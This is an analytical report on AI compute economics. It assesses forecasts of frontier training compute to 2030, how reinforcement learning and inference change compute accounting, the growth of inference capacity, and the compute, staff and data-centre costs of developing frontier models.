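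The lower end of their range, 2.5-fold, looks too low. Growth would fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold only if run length had been doubling every year, well above the white paper's figure of 26% to 50% a year. Without that increase in run length, total growth of 4- to 4.5-fold would be between 2.7- and 3.6-fold, so threefold is a more reasonable guess.

### Extending the trend to 2030

Owen published his forecast in September 2025, about 4.3 years before the start of 2030. The table shows what his range of growth rates would produce over that time.

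| Growth per year | Total growth by the start of 2030 | Largest run, starting from Grok 4 | Starting run needed to reach 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 390 times | 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 4.5 times | 640 times | 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 times | 1,000 times | 5.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A thousandfold increase by January 2030 would require annual growth at the top of Owen's range. By the end of that year, even fourfold annual growth would produce an increase of about 1,550 times. The projection differs by a factor of 4 or 5 depending on whether "2030" means the start or the end of the year.

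The forecast's two figures, "1,000 times" and 10²⁹ FLOP, agree only if the starting model used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known model when the forecast appeared, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be only 200 times that size, and a thousandfold increase would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The factor of 1,000 is most likely relative to a typical leading model of 2025. A trend fitted to several large models at each date is lower than the largest model. For example, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the starting point implied by the two figures.

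A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The often-repeated figure of 10,000 times GPT-4 comes from an earlier study of whether a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Owen also compares the growth by 2030 to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Sevilla and Edelman put at roughly 10,000-fold. That comparison fits growth measured from GPT-4, but it is about ten times too large for growth from 2025 to 2030.

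The forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP is much easier to meet than the forecast of 1,000 times Grok 4. The compute used in the largest run would have to grow 3.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030, or 2.7-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2030. Sevilla and Edelman could therefore expect a slowdown and still think the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

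A 90-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation would need about 32 million H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless single sites become far larger, a developer would have to spread the run over many of them. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres.

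### GPT-5 and the break in the pattern

OpenAI used to multiply its training compute by about 100 with each numbered generation of GPT. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

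Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive, so developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a model that used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training could be matched with 10 units and 1, reducing the total from 101 units to 11. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

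OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and each experiment would have been slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. Total development compute probably still rose, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

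Such a saving can lower the total only for a while. In the example, using ten times as much post-training raises the total from 11 units to 20. Another tenfold increase takes it to 110, more than the original model used. Reasoning training was growing so fast in 2025 that it would soon cancel out the saving, so Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, probably larger than GPT-4.5's.

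It is impossible to say how much compute GPT-5 saved, partly because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ so widely. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known size, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across more than one cluster. If he meant a tenfold jump in compute from GPT-4, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which suggests perhaps 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

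Other developers also held back on training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, while fivefold annual growth would have brought them to 56 times. The largest known training run stayed on trend because of Grok 3, which was much larger than most of its competitors. By 2025 the trend in the largest runs had become a poor guide to the compute used for the best models, but Owen's argument from scale to ability depends on the two growing together.

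### The missing figures for 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 remains unchecked. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the training compute for Astra or any other closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) released in 2026.

The *Trends in AI* dashboard still reports fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a rise of about 10,000-fold in the trend among the five largest models. At that rate, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, which suggests that most of the underlying data ends in late 2025 or early 2026. The reported rate therefore isn't evidence that growth continued through 2026.

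The hardware exists for a training run large enough to match the old trend. If the largest run had grown four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached between 3 and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 could deliver nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. But developers often use only part of a cluster for a run. Sevilla and Edelman say that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000.

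Another test would be to count very large models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so if developers become more secretive, the count could fall short even if they train that many. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates could show whether a developer has enough chips for a larger run, but not whether it has done one.

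### How reinforcement learning changes the count

The formula 6 × N × D works well for pretraining, where the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. If a developer generates four attempts of equal length and trains on only one, each training token requires 4 × 2N + 6N = 14N FLOP. An outsider who applied the formula to the training tokens would miss more than half the compute.

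Some setups also use a second model to judge the attempts, or simulate an environment for the model being trained to act in. A broad definition of training compute includes all of this, but outsiders seldom know how many attempts a developer generated or how large the judge model was.

FLOP also becomes a worse measure of the resources a run uses, because chips have lower utilisation when they generate text, as they do during reinforcement learning. If utilisation during reinforcement learning is a quarter of what it is in pretraining, and a developer gives each phase the same number of chip-hours, adding reinforcement learning doubles the run's chip-hours but raises its FLOP by only 25%. Slower growth in FLOP could therefore overstate how much developers have cut back.

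Deciding where one model's training ends and another's begins is harder still. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer builds on, so most of Grok 4's total is compute that xAI had already used for Grok 3. But a developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training involved no larger or more expensive model. For most closed models there is no such statement, and two reasonable definitions of training compute could give very different totals.

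### Forecasts with slower growth

Several more recent figures point to growth of less than fourfold a year. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that frontier training compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Over 4.3 years, the largest run would grow 51-fold from Grok 4's size to 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This rate is weak evidence of what developers will do, because it is an input to Matsuoka's scenarios, which are mainly about the economics of inference. Threefold growth a year, the rate that remains once runs stop getting longer, would give 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

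Projecting from the size of data centres gives a slightly higher figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and the largest training run kept using the same share of the largest site for the same length of time, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the start of 2030. That is close to 10²⁹ FLOP but well short of 1,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

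The supply of chips makes the higher rates harder to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs can grow faster than this for a while by taking a bigger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for all its work, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Once these developers use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more chips.

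Owen notes that in 2025 a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way, and that this capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. If runs stayed the same length and their compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would occupy about 45% of the world's capacity by the start of 2030. The developer would need that share while competitors were training their own models and customers were using more inference. If compute grew threefold a year instead, the share would be about 8%.

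## Inference compute and its trade-off with training

Training and inference compete for the world's supply of AI chips, but Owen expects leading developers to expand their compute for both by a factor of four to five each year until 2030. Epoch AI argues that inference won't crowd out training, because developers can substitute one for the other and the cheapest way to produce output of a given quality uses substantial amounts of both.

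### Ways to use more compute at inference

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model write more before answering. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 1,000-token answer take about 11 times as much compute as the answer alone.

A model can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

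1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, and 22 give 90%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts. Someone also has to identify the correct answer among them, which is easy when the answer is a program with automatic tests and hard when it is a legal opinion.

Agents use still more compute because they can work for hours. The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Most of what it has read or written stays in its context, the text it takes into account for each new token. Servers keep intermediate results for this text in memory (the "KV cache") to avoid recomputing them at every step. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests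 to many models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. The agents were mostly rereading cached text, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory.

The cost also depends on how an agent organises its work. *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check* (Lee) describes experiments at the South Korean university KAIST with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times the chip energy of an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Costs are also hard to budget for because the same model's token use on the same problem can vary 30-fold.

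Before reasoning models, extra inference compute was an inefficient way to improve results on most tasks, because a model trained only to predict text can easily carry an early mistake through a long chain of reasoning. Training with reinforcement learning helped models make better use of the extra tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, about 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

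### The cheapest mix

Suppose performance depends on training compute T and inference compute I as follows:

performance = T^a × I^b

The exponents a and b measure how much each kind of compute helps. Raising T by 1% improves performance by about a%, and raising I by 1% improves it by about b%. The gain per FLOP is therefore proportional to a/T for training and b/I for inference. If a/T is larger, the developer can get more from the same budget by moving compute from inference to training, and if b/I is larger, by moving it the other way. The mix is cheapest when the two are equal, which gives:

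training share = T / (T + I) = a / (a + b)

Epoch AI's example assumes that a tenfold increase in training can replace a tenfold increase in inference, so a and b are equal. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same result with 10 units of each, because 1 × 100 = 10 × 10. Its total would fall from 101 units to 20.

Even when the exponents are far apart, a developer should still use some of its compute for training. Suppose it would need 100,000 times more training compute to make up for a tenfold cut in inference. Then b is five times a, and the optimal share for training is 1/6, or about 17%. (Epoch AI gives 20%, which is the ratio of training to inference.) With a budget of 60 units, the developer should use 10 for training and 50 for inference. If it split its compute equally instead, it would need about 76 units to match that performance,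 only 27% more.

The number of answers a developer produces doesn't affect training's share either. If it produces Q answers with i units of compute each, its total is T + Q × i, and the same reasoning gives training a share of a/(a + b) for any Q. On these assumptions, growing demand is a reason to train more. If the exponents are again equal and the number of answers grows 100-fold at the same quality, total compute is lowest when the developer uses 10 times as much training compute. Each answer then needs a tenth of the inference compute it needed before, so total inference compute also grows tenfold.

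One way to make this exchange is to train a smaller model on more text. The model in the earlier example, with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, had a reducible error of 0.053. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half that size would need about 236 trillion tokens to reach the same error. It would take 2.4 times as much compute to train and half as much to generate each token. The developer would save compute overall if inference with the larger model would have used more than about 2.7 times that model's training compute.

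### Where the assumptions fail

At any one time, a developer can save only so much inference compute by training longer. In the Chinchilla example, a model a third of the original size would need 13 times the training compute to reach the same error. Below about a quarter of the size, no amount of training text would be enough, because the error from having too few parameters would exceed 0.053 by itself. The exponents therefore change as the model shrinks. Going from full size to half implies a training share of about 45%, while going from half to a third implies about 19%. Better methods can move these limits.

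Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Without that training, p for such a task is effectively zero, so more attempts don't help.

The calculation also assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. If it doesn't, a/(a + b) is training's share of spending instead of compute. For example, if the exponents are equal and inference costs three times as much per FLOP, the developer should split its spending equally between the two, which would give training 75% of the FLOP.

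With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer pays for training while other companies pay for most of the inference. The developer gains nothing directly from making a model cheaper to run, although it may want to do so to attract users. Epoch AI thinks this matters little at the frontier because open models tend to lag behind it. It matters more for how the world's chips are divided, since Epoch AI considers running open-weight models one likely use of the large amount of AI compute outside the leading developers.

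Timing is a more serious problem for Epoch AI's argument. The formula assumes that a developer chooses T and I together, but in practice it trains a model first and finds out later how many people want to use it. If demand is much higher than expected, the developer can train the next model for longer, but for now it has to take chips from research or turn customers away. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. A developer in that position may have less compute for training just when the formula implies it should train more.

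Compute could also shift from training towards inference if large training runs had to take place in a few data centres that couldn't get enough power, though Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030.

### How developers divide their compute

Large developers appear to use 60% to 80% of their compute for inference and the rest for training, based on Epoch AI's analysis of reported spending and energy use. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that training and inference compute are similar in size and have grown together.

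If developers had chosen the cheapest mix, these shares would mean that b is 1.5 to 4 times a. But the shares are weak evidence for the theory. The penalty for being some way from the best split is modest, as the 27% in the earlier example shows, so developers have little reason to get the split exactly right. An unexpected rise in demand could also produce the same shares.

The categories also overlap. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is the same kind of computation as answering customers, but it counts as training. When OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, the compute is inference, but its purpose is R&D. As both uses grow, the inference share becomes a worse measure of how much compute customers take away from research.

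Inference has so far left enough compute for very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Even 20% of the 2025 total, or 340,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, twice the estimate for training Grok 4. Experiments would need some of the same chips, but OpenAI's total grew fast enough for training compute to roughly quadruple each year without taking a larger share.

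### The dispute between Ord and Epoch AI

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the shift to reasoning models has caused a lasting increase in the cost of progress. In his view, reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers have to pay for those longer outputs every time the model is used. He also thinks that the gains from putting more compute into reinforcement learning are approaching their limit. That would leave longer outputs as the main source of further gains, and they give a model more time to think without making it smarter at each step.

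Ord's main evidence is OpenAI's chart for o1, which plots AIME scores against inference compute in one panel and reinforcement learning compute in the other. Each panel covers about a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, the score rose from around 20% to around 80% with more inference, but only from around 33% to around 66% with more reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning slope is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He found broadly similar results in the training curve for o3, o1's successor, and in the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5.

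The figure of 10,000 depends on how one measures the gains. With gains measured in percentage points, reinforcement learning would need about 4,000 times more compute (3.6 tenfold increases) to add 60 points. On the S-shaped scale that Owen uses for benchmark scores, where gains near 0% and 100% count for more, it would need about 11,000 times more.

Even if Ord is right about the slopes, inference need not crowd out training. If 10,000 times more training matches 100 times more inference, b is twice a, and the mix that needs the least compute gives training a third of it. That share is within the 20% to 40% that developers appear to use for training. Ord's separate point about cost would hold at any training share if each new ability needed longer outputs than the last.

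In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for a task a model can already do with enough inference. It also accepts that harder tasks often take more steps and so cost more to run at first, but it disputes the size of the gap and how long the higher cost will last.

Epoch AI questions the size of the gap because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes depend on a handful of points. It also expects the returns to reinforcement learning to have improved since o1. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer training algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it was a small part of total training cost. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000, but they don't provide a better estimate.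 Doubling the slope would make reinforcement learning about as productive as inference on the o1 chart, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have achieved that at full scale.

Epoch AI has more evidence that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

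Several changes contribute to this fall in cost. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), teach models to reason more concisely, improve the software that serves them and buy better chips. But Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models tend to be more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, however developers train them.

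Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because they are concerned with different costs. The price of any given task falls each year, but a customer who always wants the hardest task the newest model can do may keep paying as much as before. If the number of steps in the hardest tasks grew tenfold a year while the cost per step fell tenfold, those tasks would cost the same every year, even though last year's tasks became ten times cheaper. Whether a price is high also depends on what the alternative costs. Spending $50,000 on an AI system is expensive for a task that would take an employee a week, but cheap for one that would take a team a year.

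Two kinds of data would do most to settle the dispute, but neither seems to be public. The first is test scores for copies of one pretrained model that received different amounts of reinforcement learning, with each copy tested at several inference budgets on problems it had not seen. If a developer published these scores with the compute figures, researchers could calculate a and b directly and see whether they change with scale. The second is the cost per successfully completed task over several years, both for a fixed set of real work and for the hardest work each new model can do.

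### How fast inference capacity is growing

Memory often limits how fast chips can serve a model, because they have to read its parameters from memory to generate each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read them in about 0.9 milliseconds. The same read can serve many users at once, so each extra user adds little time until the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

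Long contexts reduce this advantage, because the chips also have to store and read each user's KV cache and do more arithmetic to relate new tokens to old ones. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous users per rack with 8,000 input tokens per request, and at about 130 with 25,000. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs. They could have produced only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, which are closer to long agent sessions.

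Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies his index to the chips sold so far. By this measure, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The index assumes that each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, suit this workload well. They made up about 73% of agent capacity in mid-2026 but only half of peak computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

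Per unit of peak computing power, the world's chips could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, so developers could expand inference considerably without taking a larger share of their FLOP from training. However, the index measures theoretical performance. In a test with a newer model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted speed. If older chips fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would still be correct.

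Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing faster than the amount added each quarter. Much of the recent gain also came from newer chips. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should have only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

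Demand appears to be growing faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and in an estimate for all providers. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand because they mix large and small models and include input text, which is cheaper to process than output.

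About 14 million software engineers used AI every day in 2025. If they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could have produced with 128,000-token inputs.

Smaller and better models can close much of this gap. If they cut the compute needed for a given task threefold a year, that saving and the 3.4-fold growth in capacity would together keep up with tenfold growth in demand. Epoch AI therefore expects everyday users to move to cheaper models, while prices rise for those who insist on the largest ones. For developers, the shortage would mainly affect long agent sessions, which are among the most valuable uses of their models.

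Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at the same time on the best current models. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because this component limits chip production. They then convert the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees, so the total is equivalent to the working hours of 140 million to 700 million people.

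The result depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with the best models. The estimate also leaves out construction delays and assumes that all the chips run agents. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share could run 7 million to 34 million agents using the best models, working as many hours as about 28 million to 144 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers, but this compares only hours, and an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person.

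## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Developers use the same chips to run agents for customers and to train the next model, and they pay for every hour of either use. Published figures for the cost of a model usually cover only its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on final runs. The $5 billion excludes salaries. Two forecasts of a model's cost in 2030 can therefore agree on every trend and still differ tenfold, if one counts only the final run and the other counts all R&D compute.

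### The final run

Cottier and colleagues worked out the usual method in 2024, and Epoch AI still uses their estimates. The method adds electricity to the amortised cost of the hardware:

cost of run = hardware price × (length of run / life of hardware) + electricity

Electricity adds less than a tenth to the cost at current prices. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI put the growth at 2.5-fold a year and forecast that it would stay between twofold and threefold until 2030.

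Outsiders who don't know what a developer paid for its chips can use a rental price instead, as Denain and Wu do:

cost of run = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that each chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would cost $370 million to $740 million. These are rental prices, which also cover the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit, so the amortised cost is probably close to $370 million or lower. About $400 million is a reasonable figure for the largest training run of 2025.

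Costs have risen more slowly than compute because each FLOP has become cheaper. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and cost 2.5-fold, the price per FLOP fell by about 44% a year. But Epoch AI also finds that AI chips' performance per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, which would lower the price per FLOP by 23%. Some of the remaining fall may have come from switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, but developers can't keep reducing precision indefinitely. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and the 1.3-fold chip improvement were the only saving, the cost of a run would grow about 3.5-fold a year. Extending the past trends in both cost and compute to 2030 therefore means assuming that developers will keep finding other savings.

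### Experiments and unreleased models

Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at several scales, generates synthetic training data and does basic research. It also trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending.

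| | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for compute months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For the two Chinese companies, the total is a disclosed figure and the cost of the final runs is an estimate from the rental formula. For OpenAI, both figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the final runs include GPT-4.5, whose training compute is uncertain by a factor of several. The estimates are too uncertain to justify the decimal place in 9.6%.

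The share of MiniMax's R&D compute cost that went to final runs depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed R&D compute cost includes fees to outside providers but not the cost of hardware it owns.

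The estimates are also sensitive to chip utilisation during reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu put at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the cost, so the appendix's range would make the reinforcement learning in each run two to five times as expensive.

All three shares are of spending, not FLOP. Chips are idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why, so a dollar buys fewer FLOP in experiments than in final runs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would have used about 18% of its R&D FLOP, compared with 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. The general finding still holds, because final runs would make up half of that spending only if Epoch AI had underestimated their cost by a factor of five.

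### What a follower can save

If developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from others should be able to build a similar model for much less. It can read the leader's publications, hear rumours, study how the leader's model behaves or train on its output. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide where to spend. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs.

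MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models on them, which would explain how MiniMax saved on experiments. There is a little evidence that Z.ai did something similar, since its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but GLM-5 could have learned that from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, aren't enough to settle the question.

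The shares give an idea of how much a follower could save. Suppose it repeated OpenAI's final runs of 2024 at the same cost of about $480 million. If it needed no experiments, it would save 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute bill, which matches the popular idea that a follower pays a tenth of the leader's price. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai came close to that. If final runs made up the same share of the follower's R&D compute spending as they did of MiniMax's, it would spend $2.1 billion in total and save a little under 60%. With Z.ai's share, it would spend $3.9 billion and save about 20%.

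A company that follows the frontier can save far more by starting from someone else's model. Matsuoka estimates that a follower can match the previous frontier for tens of millions of dollars by applying reinforcement learning and distillation to an open-weight model, and that this cost will fall towards $5 million by 2030. He estimates that a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as the follower's today and will cost several thousand times as much by the end of the decade. But followers are always behind the frontier, and they depend on another company to pay for the pretraining and release the weights for free.

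### Staff and other spending

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute accounted for about half the cost of developing a frontier model, counting experiments as well as the final training run. Researchers' pay was the largest other cost. Epoch AI expected compute's share to grow, though it had little public data on how fast salaries were rising.

Epoch AI has since broken down the total spending of three companies, including the cost of serving customers. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, with the share of the total in brackets.

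| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), together with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

R&D compute was the largest category at all three. The difference in inference mostly reflects how much each company sold. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion, against $53 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai over their shorter periods.

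At MiniMax, staff cost about a third as much as R&D compute, and at Z.ai about two-fifths as much. Compute therefore made up 72% to 75% of their combined cost, even though the staff figures include people who don't do research. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that compute would take a growing share, but lower pay in China could produce the same result. Together with the shares of R&D compute spent on final training runs, these ratios imply that for each dollar of final training, MiniMax spent roughly $4.40 on R&D compute (including that dollar) and $1.50 on staff, while Z.ai spent roughly $8.10 on R&D compute and $3.20 on staff.

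The two sets of MiniMax figures are slightly inconsistent. Denain and Wu count $141 million of R&D compute over four quarters, while the breakdown lists $142 million for only the last three of them, so the two must use different definitions or periods. The difference is too small to change the ranking of the categories, but it could change MiniMax's final-run share by several percentage points.

Anthropic's column is the least certain, because Epoch AI took it from The Information's reports of the company's optimistic projections. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's prospectus, as Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes it, lists $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure and $12.65 billion for total operating expenses. Epoch AI's compute estimate of $6.8 billion was nearly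 right, but it estimated all other costs at $2.9 billion, well below the $5.3 billion implied by the prospectus, which suggests that outsiders are better at estimating a developer's compute spending than its other costs.

### The price of a gigawatt

Analysts increasingly describe large clusters by the electrical power they need. Epoch AI has modelled a typical site with one gigawatt of power for its IT equipment, owned by an American hyperscaler and filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. It would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

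To add the two, the model converts the upfront cost into an annual one. It multiplies the price of each asset by a factor that covers wear and the return lenders and shareholders expect. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The total cost of ownership is $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of that, or about $5.1 billion, which implies that they cost about $21 billion to buy. The remaining $17 billion or so of the upfront cost pays for networking, buildings, land and the connection to the grid.

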